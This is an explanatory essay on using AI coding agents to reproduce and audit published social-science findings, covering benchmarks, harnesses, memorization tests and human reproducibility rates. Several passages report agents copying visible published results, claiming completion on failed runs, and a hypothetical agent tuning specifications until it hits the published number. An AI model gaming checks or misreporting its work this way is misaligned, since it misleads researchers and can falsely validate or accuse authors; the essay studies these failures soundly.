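# Can AI Agents Be Trusted to Reproduce and Audit Contested Empirical Findings?

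## What reproducing and auditing a finding involve

Reproducing a published finding means recovering its result from the data that the original researchers used. The work is slow, and hundreds of trained researchers working together have checked only a small fraction of the social-science literature. AI coding agents now do the same kind of work in hours, often for a few dollars. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and acts on the results without a person approving each step. It runs in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, files and working loop. Claude Code and Codex are two common harnesses. The choice of harness affects the outcome. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had the same model, GPT-5.4, rebuild published analyses in three harnesses, and it did better in the open-source OpenCode than in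 the other two.

People ask agents to recover a finding's numbers, but also to look for errors, try other analyses, and judge whether the finding stands. How much to trust the answer depends on which of these tasks the agent did, and researchers do not agree on what to call them.

### What the terms mean

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open research, now distinguishes three checks in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). A reproduction applies the same analysis to the same data. A robustness check applies other justifiable analyses to the same data. A replication tests the same question with independent data. The Center admits that it had added to the confusion over these terms, because some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication.

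*A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) further divides reproduction by which materials the checker has. The checker may run a study's posted code on its posted data. Recreating the result from the paper's description, without the code, is harder, and Kohler and colleagues call it re-implementation. "Audit" is a looser term for an examination of a published study that may combine reproduction, robustness checks and a search for errors, and that ends in a verdict.

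SCORE, a program of 865 researchers funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, ran all of these checks on social-science papers from 2009 to 2018 and found that a paper's result on one check was only weakly related to its result on another. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues recovered the published numbers at least approximately for 72.1% of 145 papers (*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*). In SCORE's robustness study, 74% of independent reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found an effect within a narrow band around the original one, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Replications succeeded for 49% of 164 papers.

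### One gap and its possible causes

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. The published treatment effect is 0.18, with p = 0.03. Someone runs the code in the replication package (the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a paper) and gets 0.12, with p = 0.08.

The effect size is how much the outcome changes with the treatment. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. By that standard, the published effect is significant, but the recomputed effect, which is a third smaller, is not.

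The rerun shows only that this code, on this machine, with these files, does not give the published number. That alone does not refute the finding. A re-implementation from the paper's text might return 0.18, which would suggest that the deposited script was outdated. A robustness check might show that forty reasonable specifications give estimates spread between 0.10 and 0.20, in which case the gap would matter little. A specification is one full set of analytical choices: sample, variables, controls, statistical model and standard errors. A replication with new participants could give an estimate of zero even if the rerun had matched the paper exactly.

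The causes of such a gap range from trivial differences to problems that invalidate the finding. A newer version of a statistics library may have different defaults. The authors may have mistyped a number or left an exclusion out of the write-up. The auditor may have made a mistake. Or the authors may have tried many specifications and reported only the best one.

Some real gaps between published and reproduced results have mundane causes. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked agents to recover 72 published coefficients on immigration and support for social policy. Neither the original article nor its supplement explained how the original researchers had handled the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in an income variable. That omission and three others like it changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. One mismatch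 remained even when the agents had the original code, because a coefficient was misprinted with two significance stars instead of one.

The numbers in the invented case narrow the search a little. If the p-values come from ordinary two-sided tests, the published result implies a standard error (a measure of the estimate's statistical uncertainty) of about 0.083, and the rerun implies about 0.069. Auditors often suspect a difference in clustering, which is how observations are grouped when computing standard errors. Clustering can't fully explain this discrepancy, because in an ordinary regression it doesn't change the coefficient. A change of units can't fully explain it either, because it would shrink the effect and the standard error in proportion and leave p unchanged. A sample 45% larger would reduce the standard error by roughly a sixth, as happened here, so an auditor might first look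 for an exclusion that was applied in the paper but is missing from the deposited code. Extra control variables could also reduce the standard error, so a missing exclusion is only one possibility.

### The steps of an audit, and what trust means at each

An audit usually runs in this order: obtain the materials, run or rebuild the analysis, compare the numbers, diagnose the differences, try other specifications, reach a verdict, and report. An agent can be dependable at one step and very poor at the next, so "trusted" has to be defined separately for each step.

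Many audits end at the first step, obtaining the data and code. Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers and obtained the authors' data for 146 of them; they had both data and code for 122. Files can also change. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe replication packages that appeared to have changed after publication. To be trusted at this step, an agent must work from the right version and report plainly when something essential is missing. SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark built by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, includes a few tasks that can't be done with the files supplied, and the only correct answer is to say so.

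Old code rarely runs unchanged, because it points to folders on the author's laptop or needs a package that the new machine lacks. An agent that runs it should fix what stops it from running and leave the analysis alone. An agent that rebuilds the analysis should derive every number from the data. This second requirement needs stating because Kohler and colleagues found that, in early versions of their system, agents with access to the published results would often copy them.

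Comparing the numbers calls for a yardstick that the auditor fixes beforehand, because reasonable yardsticks disagree. Here are five, applied to the invented case.

| Yardstick | Rule | 0.18 against 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, Miske and colleagues | Every statistic within 15% of the original, p-values within 0.05 | Not reproduced: the effect is 33% off |
| Letter grade, Kohler and colleagues | A up to 2% off, B up to 20%, C up to 40%, lower grades beyond | C |
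| Scaled distance, Kohler and colleagues | Difference divided by the original standard error | About 0.7, well inside the 95% confidence interval |
| Significance, Dreber and Johannesson | Same direction and still significant | Fails at the 5% level |
| Relative effect size, Dreber and Johannesson | New effect divided by the original | 0.67 |

A rerun is supposed to use the same sample, so a correct one should match the original, apart from rounding, unless the method involves random draws. The scaled distance makes the gap look harmless because it compares the gap with a confidence interval, which describes how much estimates would vary across fresh samples.

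Next, the auditor diagnoses the cause of each discrepancy, which may be its own mistake. Kohler and colleagues sort discrepancies into human error and agent error. Human error covers missing data and papers whose descriptions don't match their code. Agent error covers summarizing the paper's methods incorrectly and writing code that departs from the summary. An agent can be trusted at this step only if it assigns fault correctly, because blaming the authors for its own error would accuse them falsely.

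An auditor who tests other specifications may choose them for their results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, guard against this by having one agent list the possible choices and another discard the invalid ones before anything is estimated. In the 0.18 case, a hypothetical from Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, an agent instead swaps controls, trims the sample and redefines variables until it gets the published figure. An auditor who wanted to discredit the paper could make the same kinds of changes until the finding disappeared.

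Reaching a verdict is a separate step from producing the estimates. In one crowdsourced project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues note in their paper on the same question that the share of a team's results favoring the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. A trustworthy agent states its rule for getting from estimates to a conclusion and applies that rule regardless of who is asking.

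The last step is the report, which should disclose every specification the agent ran, including the ones that failed, and grade each flag (a single alleged error or discrepancy) by how much it matters. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated workflow over 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, but a reader cannot tell from that total how many conclusions are wrong.

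### How often people succeed

Agents' work should be judged against a human standard, and a good one appeared in September 2026. The Institute for Replication, which organizes large-scale checks of social science, had spent two years checking articles in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. Brodeur and colleagues report that 67 independent teams, following one protocol, completed reports on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible.

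Teams that started from the authors' final dataset fully reproduced 58.2% of articles, partly reproduced 32.8% and could not reproduce 9.0%. When they started from the raw data, those figures were 28.4%, 34.3% and 37.3%. Most of the problems arose before the final analysis, when researchers clean the data, apply exclusions and construct variables. Raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of articles, as were the scripts for cleaning them.

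SCORE's older and broader sample also shows less agreement when less of the original material is available. Miske and colleagues reached at least approximate agreement for 88.1% of papers when they had data and code, 72.9% when they had only the data, and 38.1% when they had to reassemble the dataset from its sources.

Documentation seems to matter too. Among the *Psychological Science* packages, teams could fully reproduce 87.5% of those with a clear README (the file of instructions) from the final data, compared with 48.3% of those with an unclear README and 50.0% of those with none. But only about a quarter of the packages had a clear README, and careful authors probably write both better instructions and better code, so the README itself may not explain the difference.

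The teams also found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Of those articles, 59.5% had only minor problems that were unlikely to change how anyone reads the result. The other 40.5% had at least one problem that could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation.

All these rates depend on the state of the packages as much as on the skill of the people using them. An agent that claimed to have fully reproduced the same 64 articles from raw data would deserve suspicion, because many of those articles did not have fully shared raw data.

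### Contested findings and the price of checking

Some findings are disputed because of how the researchers built the data. Economists, for example, must assemble measures of inequality from tax records, surveys and national accounts that do not fit together neatly. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) publicized an AI audit in this field that covered 138 papers.

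Other disputes concern method. Gao and Xiao's agents audited ten published studies. In one, the effect kept its sign in 95% of the valid specifications but stayed significant in only 3%. The decisive choice was the level at which to cluster the standard errors, and the validating agent rated the paper's own choice invalid. The original authors might well disagree, and rerunning their code would not settle the disagreement.

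Political stakes make both kinds of dispute worse. In the immigration project, 73 teams analyzed the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later reanalysis linked researchers' prior views to the specifications they chose and the conclusions they reported. A single human auditor of such a finding also has prior views.

One rerun of an uncontroversial result is enough for most readers, but a contested result needs many specifications and preferably many analysts, which almost no one could manage until recently. A well-known project of this kind in finance took 343 researchers about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao followed its design with 150 Claude Code agents, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, for $1,558 and about 25 hours, and they put the cost of their later audits at tens of dollars per paper. Narrower checks cost less. In *ReproRepo* (2026),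 an automated search for reproducibility problems in the code behind machine-learning papers cost between $1.26 and $1.53 per paper with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Prices are falling quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) estimate that the lowest price of catching half the errors in their benchmark dropped about 90-fold in a year.

Cheap audits could also correct a selection bias in published checks. Dreber and Johannesson warn that published comments on individual economics papers are probably unrepresentative, since a comment showing that a result fails is more likely to be published than one showing that it holds. At a few dollars per audit, someone could audit every paper on both sides of a dispute and publish all the results. But a partisan could also audit one paper twenty times and publish only the harshest report.

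## Running the authors' code on the authors' data

A rerun seems the easiest check to give an agent, because the authors' code already contains their analytical choices. The agent only has to get the code working and compare its output with the published numbers, though getting it working can be most of the labor. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) cites an earlier study in which about 74% of shared scripts in the statistical language R failed to run on a clean machine.

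### From a package to a number

Rueda (2017) studies whether polling station size affects vote buying in Colombia. Xu and Yang (2026) use that study in *Scaling Reproducibility* to demonstrate an automated workflow in which Claude picks the next step and interprets error messages. Fixed programs do all the calculations, so the same package always gives the same numbers.

The workflow found the link to the replication package in the paper's PDF and downloaded the files. It adjusted folder paths and settings so that the code would run unattended, then ran all 25 scripts, written for the statistics program Stata, and logged every regression they produced. It rounded each coefficient to the number of decimals printed in the paper and found exact matches for 31 of 35. The other four depend on a survey file that the package omits because the file's owner restricts access. The whole job, including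 extra statistical tests and a written report, took less than four minutes.

The verdict was "largely reproducible", which sounds like mild criticism of the paper. But every coefficient that the workflow could compute had matched.

A general-purpose coding agent does the same job without the programmed stages. For SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to read the README files, find the script that starts the analysis, install its dependencies, run everything, and answer questions using only the output. They also told it to change the original code only when strictly necessary and to log each error and fix.

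The log matters because some repairs are riskier than others. Replacing a path to the author's Dropbox folder can't change a coefficient if the new path leads to the same file. Installing a newer version of a package might change one. If the agent writes a substitute for a missing function, it has done part of the analysis itself, and the result is no longer purely a rerun.

### What SocSci-Repro-Bench measured

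The benchmark covers 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each paper's code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They threw out a test statistic that came to 3.73 in two runs and 3.74 in the third. From the results they kept, they wrote 221 tasks, two to seven per paper. Of these, 89 require a specific estimate, 93 are about a plot, and 29 need only a yes or no. For the remaining ten, the package lacks the necessary data, so the correct answer is "No Data".

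Research assistants then removed names, titles and anything else that might identify a paper, along with any files of finished results. The agents had no web access, and each went through the full set three times.

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no output | 0% | 17.8% |
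| Correct answers among tasks with output | 93.4% | 75.5% |
| "No Data" tasks answered correctly | 100% | 100% |

The paper scores are lower because one wrong answer fails the whole paper, and a paper has about four tasks on average. If mistakes fell at random, an agent with 93.4% task accuracy would get all four right about 76% of the time (0.934 to the fourth power), close to Claude Code's 78.0%. The same calculation for Codex gives 15%, less than half of its actual 35.8%. Codex's mistakes must therefore cluster in particular papers, as would happen if a package that won't run causes every task in a paper to fail.

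The paper score usually matters most for an audit, because people want to know whether a whole paper holds up, not just a single coefficient. By that measure, Claude Code got something wrong in more than one in five papers, although the correct answers were obtainable.

Codex sometimes produced no output, mostly because of missing packages and machine-specific paths, but those failures are at least visible, so its wrong answers are a worse problem. When Codex did produce an answer, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, and anyone comparing a wrong answer with the paper would have recorded a discrepancy that didn't exist.

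The gap between the two agents depends partly on their instructions. With the prompt written for Claude Code, Codex answered only 47.2% of tasks correctly. Alizadeh and colleagues raised this to 62.1% by adding guidance on fixing paths and dependencies. The new prompt also told Codex to write its own runnable script and convert any Stata code to R, so on Stata packages it had to translate the authors' code, which is harder than running it. Codex gave no output on 38.9% of Stata tasks, compared with 9.6% of R tasks.

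Both agents recognized all ten impossible tasks, though they did so less reliably once they could read the published paper. Agents in other tests have been much worse at admitting failure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of ten models, run in Claude Code, on a benchmark of 97 scientific workflows. In three quarters of the failed runs, the agent still reported that the work was complete.

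Apart from the ten impossible tasks, the benchmark contains only results that a person had already recovered three times from the same files. A competent person would therefore score close to 100%, and these percentages don't estimate how much of the literature reproduces. The human teams that checked *Psychological Science* had a lower success rate, but their papers hadn't been filtered this way, so the difference doesn't show that the agent is better at reproducing results.

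### Testing for memorization

Language models may well have been trained on many of these papers. An agent that had memorized a published coefficient could report it without running any code, and the answer would look like a perfect reproduction. Alizadeh and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to identify each paper from its anonymized files. Claude Code gave the exact title for 18.5% of papers and the exact authors for 20.4%, and it got title, authors, journal and year all right for 11.1%. Codex mostly answered that it didn't know and never got all four. They take this as evidence against memorization, which is persuasive for Codex but less so for Claude Code, which produced ten exact titles. An exact title is hard to guess from variable names, so either the model recognized those studies or some clue had survived the anonymizing. Still,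 those ten papers can't explain Claude Code's score, because even if it had recalled every answer for them, it would have needed to get roughly 92% of the other tasks right by some other means.

Another way to test for memorization is to compare papers published before and after a model's training data ended, because the model can't have memorized the later ones. Claude Code answered 93.3% of tasks correctly for papers from before its cutoff of April 2025 and 96.2% for later ones. Codex, with a cutoff of May 2024, scored 62.9% and 62.5%. The comparison is stronger for Codex, since 23 of the 54 papers came out after its cutoff and only eight after Claude Code's.

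The most worrying result came from CORE-Bench, an older benchmark from 2024 with 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. All of its packages come from CodeOcean, a platform that requires authors to deposit a complete computing environment with their code. CORE-Bench leaves titles and authors visible, and both agents answered every task correctly on its 28 social-science papers. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed the identifying details, Claude Code fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex to 76.5%.

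They conclude that the original version of the test doesn't distinguish looking up an answer from computing it. That is probably part of the explanation. But the share of tasks on which Codex produced no answer also rose, from zero to 16.7%, and taking an author's name out of a file shouldn't stop a script from running. Codex may have been answering some tasks from what it knew about the paper, without a working run, or the anonymizing may have removed something that the scripts or the agent needed, and the scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

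This matters especially for contested findings, because the agent can nearly always identify the paper it is auditing and may have read years of argument about it. Anonymizing the paper is rarely practical in these cases. A more realistic safeguard is to accept a number only if the log links it to an output file that the code produced during the audit.

### Repairing broken code

SocSci-Repro-Bench measures repairing and running code together, while Shah and colleagues tested repair separately. They took five social-science studies whose R code reproduced the published results and planted faults in copies of that code, creating 130 broken versions. The simplest had wrong paths, missing packages or typos. Others had outdated packages, missing variables or small missing pieces of code, and the hardest lacked whole functions or blocks of the analysis, often along with simpler faults. A repair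 counted only if the output matched that of the intact code.

They compared two ways of using a model. With prompting, a program sent the model the broken script and the error log, ran the script the model returned, and repeated this up to five times. With an agent, the model had up to 20 minutes to open and edit files and rerun the analysis. The comparison below uses only the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, including in the Claude Code harness.

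| Planted faults | Prompting, with paper and supporting scripts | Agent in OpenCode | Agent in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, packages, typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Outdated packages, missing variables | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing parts of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The model is the same in every column, so the gains come from letting it explore and retry, and from how well the harness supports that. More information also helped. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, only with prompting. It repaired 42.9% of the hardest cases when given only the script and the error log, and 71.4% when also given the paper, the supporting scripts and fuller instructions.

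The 130 cases come from only five studies, so they are far from independent. The correct outputs were also in the same container as the broken code, and nothing in the setup prevented the agents from reading them. Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that no agent had done so before finishing its repair.

The bottom row of the table should make an auditor cautious. An agent that fills in a missing function is guessing what the authors did. Shah and colleagues could check each guess against the intact study, but an auditor has only the printed numbers. If the rewritten step gives a different number from the paper, either the agent's guess or the finding may be wrong. If the agent keeps rewriting until the number matches, the auditor learns very little from the match.

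### Hundreds of packages at once

To test their workflow on real replication packages, Xu and Yang sampled 384 quantitative papers from three leading political science journals, eight per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 109 had no package to download and another 24 had restricted data. The workflow reproduced every coefficient in the main regression tables of 237 of the remaining 251 papers (94.4%), though in ten of those it first had to fix errors in the authors' code. Only three papers fell into the lowest category, with fewer than half of their coefficients matching.

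In this sample, papers failed mostly because nobody had posted usable materials. Xu and Yang estimate that 29.6% of papers were fully reproducible before the journals adopted their transparency policies in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% afterward. They credit the policies, especially running authors' code before publication. Other habits may also have changed in those years, but the timing of the improvement at each journal fits the policy explanation. Prepublication checks also help explain the 94.4%, since someone had already confirmed that the package worked for many of the newer papers.

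The 94.4% figure may be a little generous. The workflow compares only regression coefficients, not standard errors, figures or descriptive tables. It pairs the coefficients in the paper with those in the code's output by finding the best overall match, and a long script that prints hundreds of coefficients could easily include a 0.02 that matches by accident. People reviewed the failures but not the successes, so false matches could have gone unnoticed. Xu and Yang also improved the workflow as new packages broke it, so the figure measures its performance after tuning rather than on a first attempt.

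The second half of the project suggests that the tuning carries over to new papers. It covers studies that use instrumental variables, a method that estimates a treatment's effect using a third variable, which researchers assume influences the outcome only through the treatment. An earlier team had spent about four years collecting and reanalyzing 67 such studies, and had checked the key estimates by hand. The workflow reproduced 55 of them unaided. The packages for the other 12 had disappeared from public archives, but the workflow reproduced those too once Xu and Yang supplied copies saved from the earlier project. It then reproduced all 25 newer studies that they added.

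Once the code was running, the workflow could apply the same diagnostic tests to all 92 studies within days. The instrumental-variable estimates were typically about three times as large as those from ordinary regression, and in observational studies the gap was wider where the instrument was only weakly related to the treatment. This pattern is consistent with the earlier team's argument that the method's central assumption fails in many studies. But the tests can't establish whether it fails in any particular study, and the workflow doesn't assess that.

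Packages elsewhere are often messier. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, a 2026 paper on a shared platform for computing experiments, covers three case studies in networking, molecular simulation and genomics. In the genomics case, the agent could work alone only on the stages managed by formal workflow software. For the loose scripts around those stages, an expert had to explain how the computation fit together. The paper concludes that better-organized files would have helped more than a more capable model.

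### How quickly the scores date

When CORE-Bench appeared in 2024, the best agent solved about a fifth of its hardest tasks, which require an agent to install the software and run the code itself. In late 2025, its maintainers tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the harness they had built for the benchmark. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists a score of 42.22%. About a week later, the maintainers heard from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had run the same model in Claude Code. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists that combination at 77.78%, at about half the cost. After also correcting some grading errors by hand, the maintainers announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

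The first result understated what Opus 4.5 could do, because the same model scored higher within days. But Claude Code is not the better harness for every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in CORE-Agent, according to Alizadeh and colleagues, and only 42.22% in Claude Code.

*REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is harder to interpret. It gave agents 112 social-science papers with their reproduction packages and asked them to grade each paper from 1 (the major findings don't reproduce) to 4 (they fully reproduce). The correct grades came from published reports by human reproducers. One paper, for example, got a 3 because its authors had rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

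The best existing agent chose the right grade for 21.4% of papers, when random guessing would get 25%. Hu and colleagues then built an agent that reached 36.6%, which is still below the 43% that a program would score by answering "4" every time, because 48 of the 112 papers have that grade. *PaperRepro* (2026) has since reported the best overall result on the benchmark, using one stage to run the code and another to judge the outcome.

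Alizadeh and colleagues compare their results with the 36.6% and see a qualitative advance. The CORE-Bench scores show that agents had improved, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement. In REPRO-Bench, agents judge entire papers, including some deliberately chosen for their flaws, whereas in SocSci-Repro-Bench they reproduce single results, nearly all of which are known to reproduce. An agent could be excellent at reproducing such results and still judge papers inaccurately.

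Publication delays make the problem worse. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audits 40 published records. One came out three days after acceptance, but the newest model it had tested was already about 287 days old. The audit recommends attention to grammar, because a statement that a named model scored 68% in a given month stays true, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" may already be false when it reaches a reader.

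The scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex need the same treatment, since newer models have replaced both. The best available hint of what the newer models can do is Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows such as analyzing data and running simulations. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra, all models from 2026. The September survey found only one other test of scientific work for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a mathematics benchmark. Terminal-Bench Science doesn't measure whether models can reproduce a published paper from its replication package.

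## Rebuilding an analysis without the authors' code

Rerunning the authors' script repeats any mistakes in it. If one line drops the wrong respondents, the agent's run drops them too, and its numbers still match the paper. An agent that writes new code from the paper's description does not copy that line. If its estimate still agrees with the published one, that is better evidence than a successful rerun, because two separately written pieces of code have produced the same number from the same data.

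A mismatch is harder to interpret because papers leave out details that the agent has to guess. One paper in Kohler and colleagues' test set relies on identifying Democrats in the data but doesn't give the number that marks them. Claude Code wrongly assumed it was 100, while the agent running in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. People have the same trouble. SCORE's human checkers also recovered fewer results when they had the data but not the code.

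So a mismatch is a reason to look further, and some tools treat it that way. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that redoes a paper's statistical analyses and flags potential problems. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out errors in how the data were collected or recorded, because the agent still works from the authors' data.

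### Keeping the published numbers away from the agent

A match also means little if the agent already had the answer. Kohler and colleagues designed their final pipeline to stop agents from copying published results, which their early agents often did when the results were visible. They chose 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible, so a failure probably comes from the description, the supplied data or the agent rather than from a replication package that never worked.

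In the pipeline's first step, a language model reads the whole PDF and writes a structured account of the research question, the data, the filters, how the variables are constructed and the regression formula behind each table, leaving out the results. A program checks the table descriptions for stray numerals. Another model call transcribes the paper's tables, and the pipeline then blanks every value and significance star, leaving only the row and column labels. A third step selects the least processed version of the data files available, so that the agent has to redo as much of the cleaning as possible.

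The agent receives the data, the blank tables and the description of the methods. It writes one Python script per table to fill in the blanks, and a program compares each cell with the original. None of the 48 papers used Python for its analysis (most used Stata or R), so an agent that remembered the authors' code would still have to translate it.

The paper and the original package stayed on the same machine, in folders the agent was not allowed to open. Kohler and colleagues enforced the ban by checking each run afterward. They scanned it for forbidden file paths and web addresses, had GPT-5.4-mini review it, and looked for scripts that contained typed-in results instead of calculations. They inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which information had leaked. Anyone auditing a contested paper could be stricter by keeping the PDF on another computer.

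Hiding the paper makes the agent depend on a summary, which may omit something the paper contains. On a subset of ten papers, a looser, free-form summary lowered the average grade by about a third of a letter. Grades vary at least that much between repeated runs, so the exact format of the summary may not matter much.

### How much the agents recovered

The 48 papers contain 222 tables with 5,149 regression coefficients. Among the coefficients the agents produced, the best three of seven combinations of model and harness matched the published sign 85% to 91% of the time. Always guessing "positive" would have matched it 68% of the time. For the best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, over 80% of the coefficients it produced also fell within the published 95% confidence interval.

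These percentages leave out the coefficients that an agent failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it was supposed to estimate, so it got the right sign for about 78% of the full set, and its estimates fell inside the interval for roughly 70%.

An estimate can also fall inside the interval and still be far from the published one. In the invented example of a published effect of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.083, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34. A rebuilt estimate of 0.03 would count as a success, even though a reader would conclude from it that the treatment did almost nothing. Exact agreement was much less common. After rounding, a little over 40% of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced matched the published ones. With results averaged over each paper, no agent earned an A (within about 2%) on more than a fifth of papers, or an A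 or B (within about 20%) on more than 63%.

The harness made a large difference. GPT-5.4 matched the sign of 91% of coefficients in OpenCode but only 75% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler open-source harness. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 performed about as well as the two GPT models in Codex, somewhat worse than GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. OpenCode's advantage may come partly from more effort, since GPT-5.4 made more than twice as many tool calls there as the other combinations did, and also took longer and cost more. An auditor who uses a cheaper setup may get a worse answer from the same model.

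Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each rebuild 20 of the papers three times. More than 80% of tables got grades no more than one letter apart. But when they compared the same coefficient across two runs by the same agent, with identical instructions and data, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than the published margin of error (1.96 of the original standard errors). A single failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper, and several independent runs should come before any accusation.

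Memorization doesn't seem to explain the successes. On ten further papers, the agents did slightly better on the five from after the models' August 2025 knowledge cutoff than on the five from before it, though ten papers are too few to rule out a small effect of memorization.

### One claim at a time

Disputes usually concern a single claim rather than every number in a paper's tables. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 180 published studies from SCORE, with one plain-language claim for each. Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim, the data and the full paper, but not the authors' code. In each of five independent runs per study, it had to commit to one analysis, run it and report whether the claim held. Holtdirk and colleagues averaged the five effect sizes and took the majority conclusion.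 They registered the plan in June 2026, before running the main analysis.

To compare studies with different outcomes, they converted every result to Cohen's d. For two groups, d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so d = 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Other results can be converted to d from their test statistics. The usual method turns a t-statistic into a correlation, r = t/√(t² + df), where df is the degrees of freedom (roughly the sample size minus the number of estimated quantities), and then into d = 2r/√(1 − r²). For example, a comparison of two groups of 50 people with t = 2 gives a d of about 0.40.

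Eleven studies never yielded a usable effect size. The table gives the results for the other 169 and for a subset of 82 that human analysts had also reanalyzed.

| | Agent, all 169 studies | Agent, 82 studies | Human analysts, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 of the original d | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 of the original d | 50% | 65% | 66% |

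The 24% reflects a much stricter standard than the 80% that Kohler and colleagues report for their interval. In the example with two groups of 50, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, eight times as far as the strict tolerance here. A change in t from 2.0 to 2.3 would be enough to fall outside the strict tolerance.

The full sample also mixes two kinds of data. Most of the 82 studies came with the original data, but some of the others came only with data that a later replication team had collected. Even a perfect analyst would often get a different number from new data. This could matter a lot, since subtracting the 82 from the total leaves 87 studies for which the agent came within 0.05 only about 9% of the time and reached the original conclusion about two thirds of the time. The 40% figure is the better estimate of how well Opus 4.7 recovers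 an effect from a study's own data.

Two other models did somewhat better on effect sizes across the full set. GPT-5.5 came within 0.05 for 34% of studies, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, did so for 31%. Their conclusions matched the original 81% and 83% of the time, about as often as Opus 4.7's did.

Some runs produced errors large enough to distort an average. In nine of them, the agent ran a rank-based test on five observations, got a statistic of 15 and reported it as a z-score, which converted to a Cohen's d of about 40,000. Holtdirk and colleagues had planned to review any d above 10, and this check caught 20 of their 6,300 runs. Without such a check, an automated audit could have published an average that included these errors.

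The human figures come from Multi100, SCORE's robustness study, in which 507 analysts reanalyzed 100 studies, with at least five analysts per study. Its report, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), gives an agreement rate of 74% because it counts every reanalysis separately. Nearly all the disagreements were null or inconclusive results, and only 2% of reanalyses found the opposite effect. The 83% in the table counts studies, after combining the analysts' answers for each. Voting also helped the agent reach 95%, so neither figure describes what a single analyst or a single run would conclude.

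### Accuracy or anchoring?

Holtdirk and colleagues also varied how much of the paper the agent could read, which made little difference to the results. Opus 4.7 came within 0.05 of the published effect for 24% of studies when given the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. With a tolerance of 0.20, the figures were 50%, 52% and 46%.

Yet across the 82 studies, the agent's effect sizes correlated more strongly with the published ones (0.46) than with the average estimates of other people who had analyzed the same data (0.11). The agent may have anchored on the published results, meaning that it saw them and settled on analyses that gave similar ones.

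The best evidence against anchoring on the published results comes from the runs with only the abstract. Removing the methods section left those results in view, so it couldn't test for anchoring. Cutting the paper down to its abstract removed the results section and the tables, which should have made an agent that relied on the printed statistics do much worse. The agent's strict success rate fell by only two percentage points. Holtdirk and colleagues also checked the agent's reasoning for evidence of copying and found none. When they asked Opus 4.7 what it remembered of the 180 papers, it reported knowing 14, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published one. The agents that Kohler and colleagues tested recovered the sign of most estimates without seeing any results, so agents can do this work without copying.

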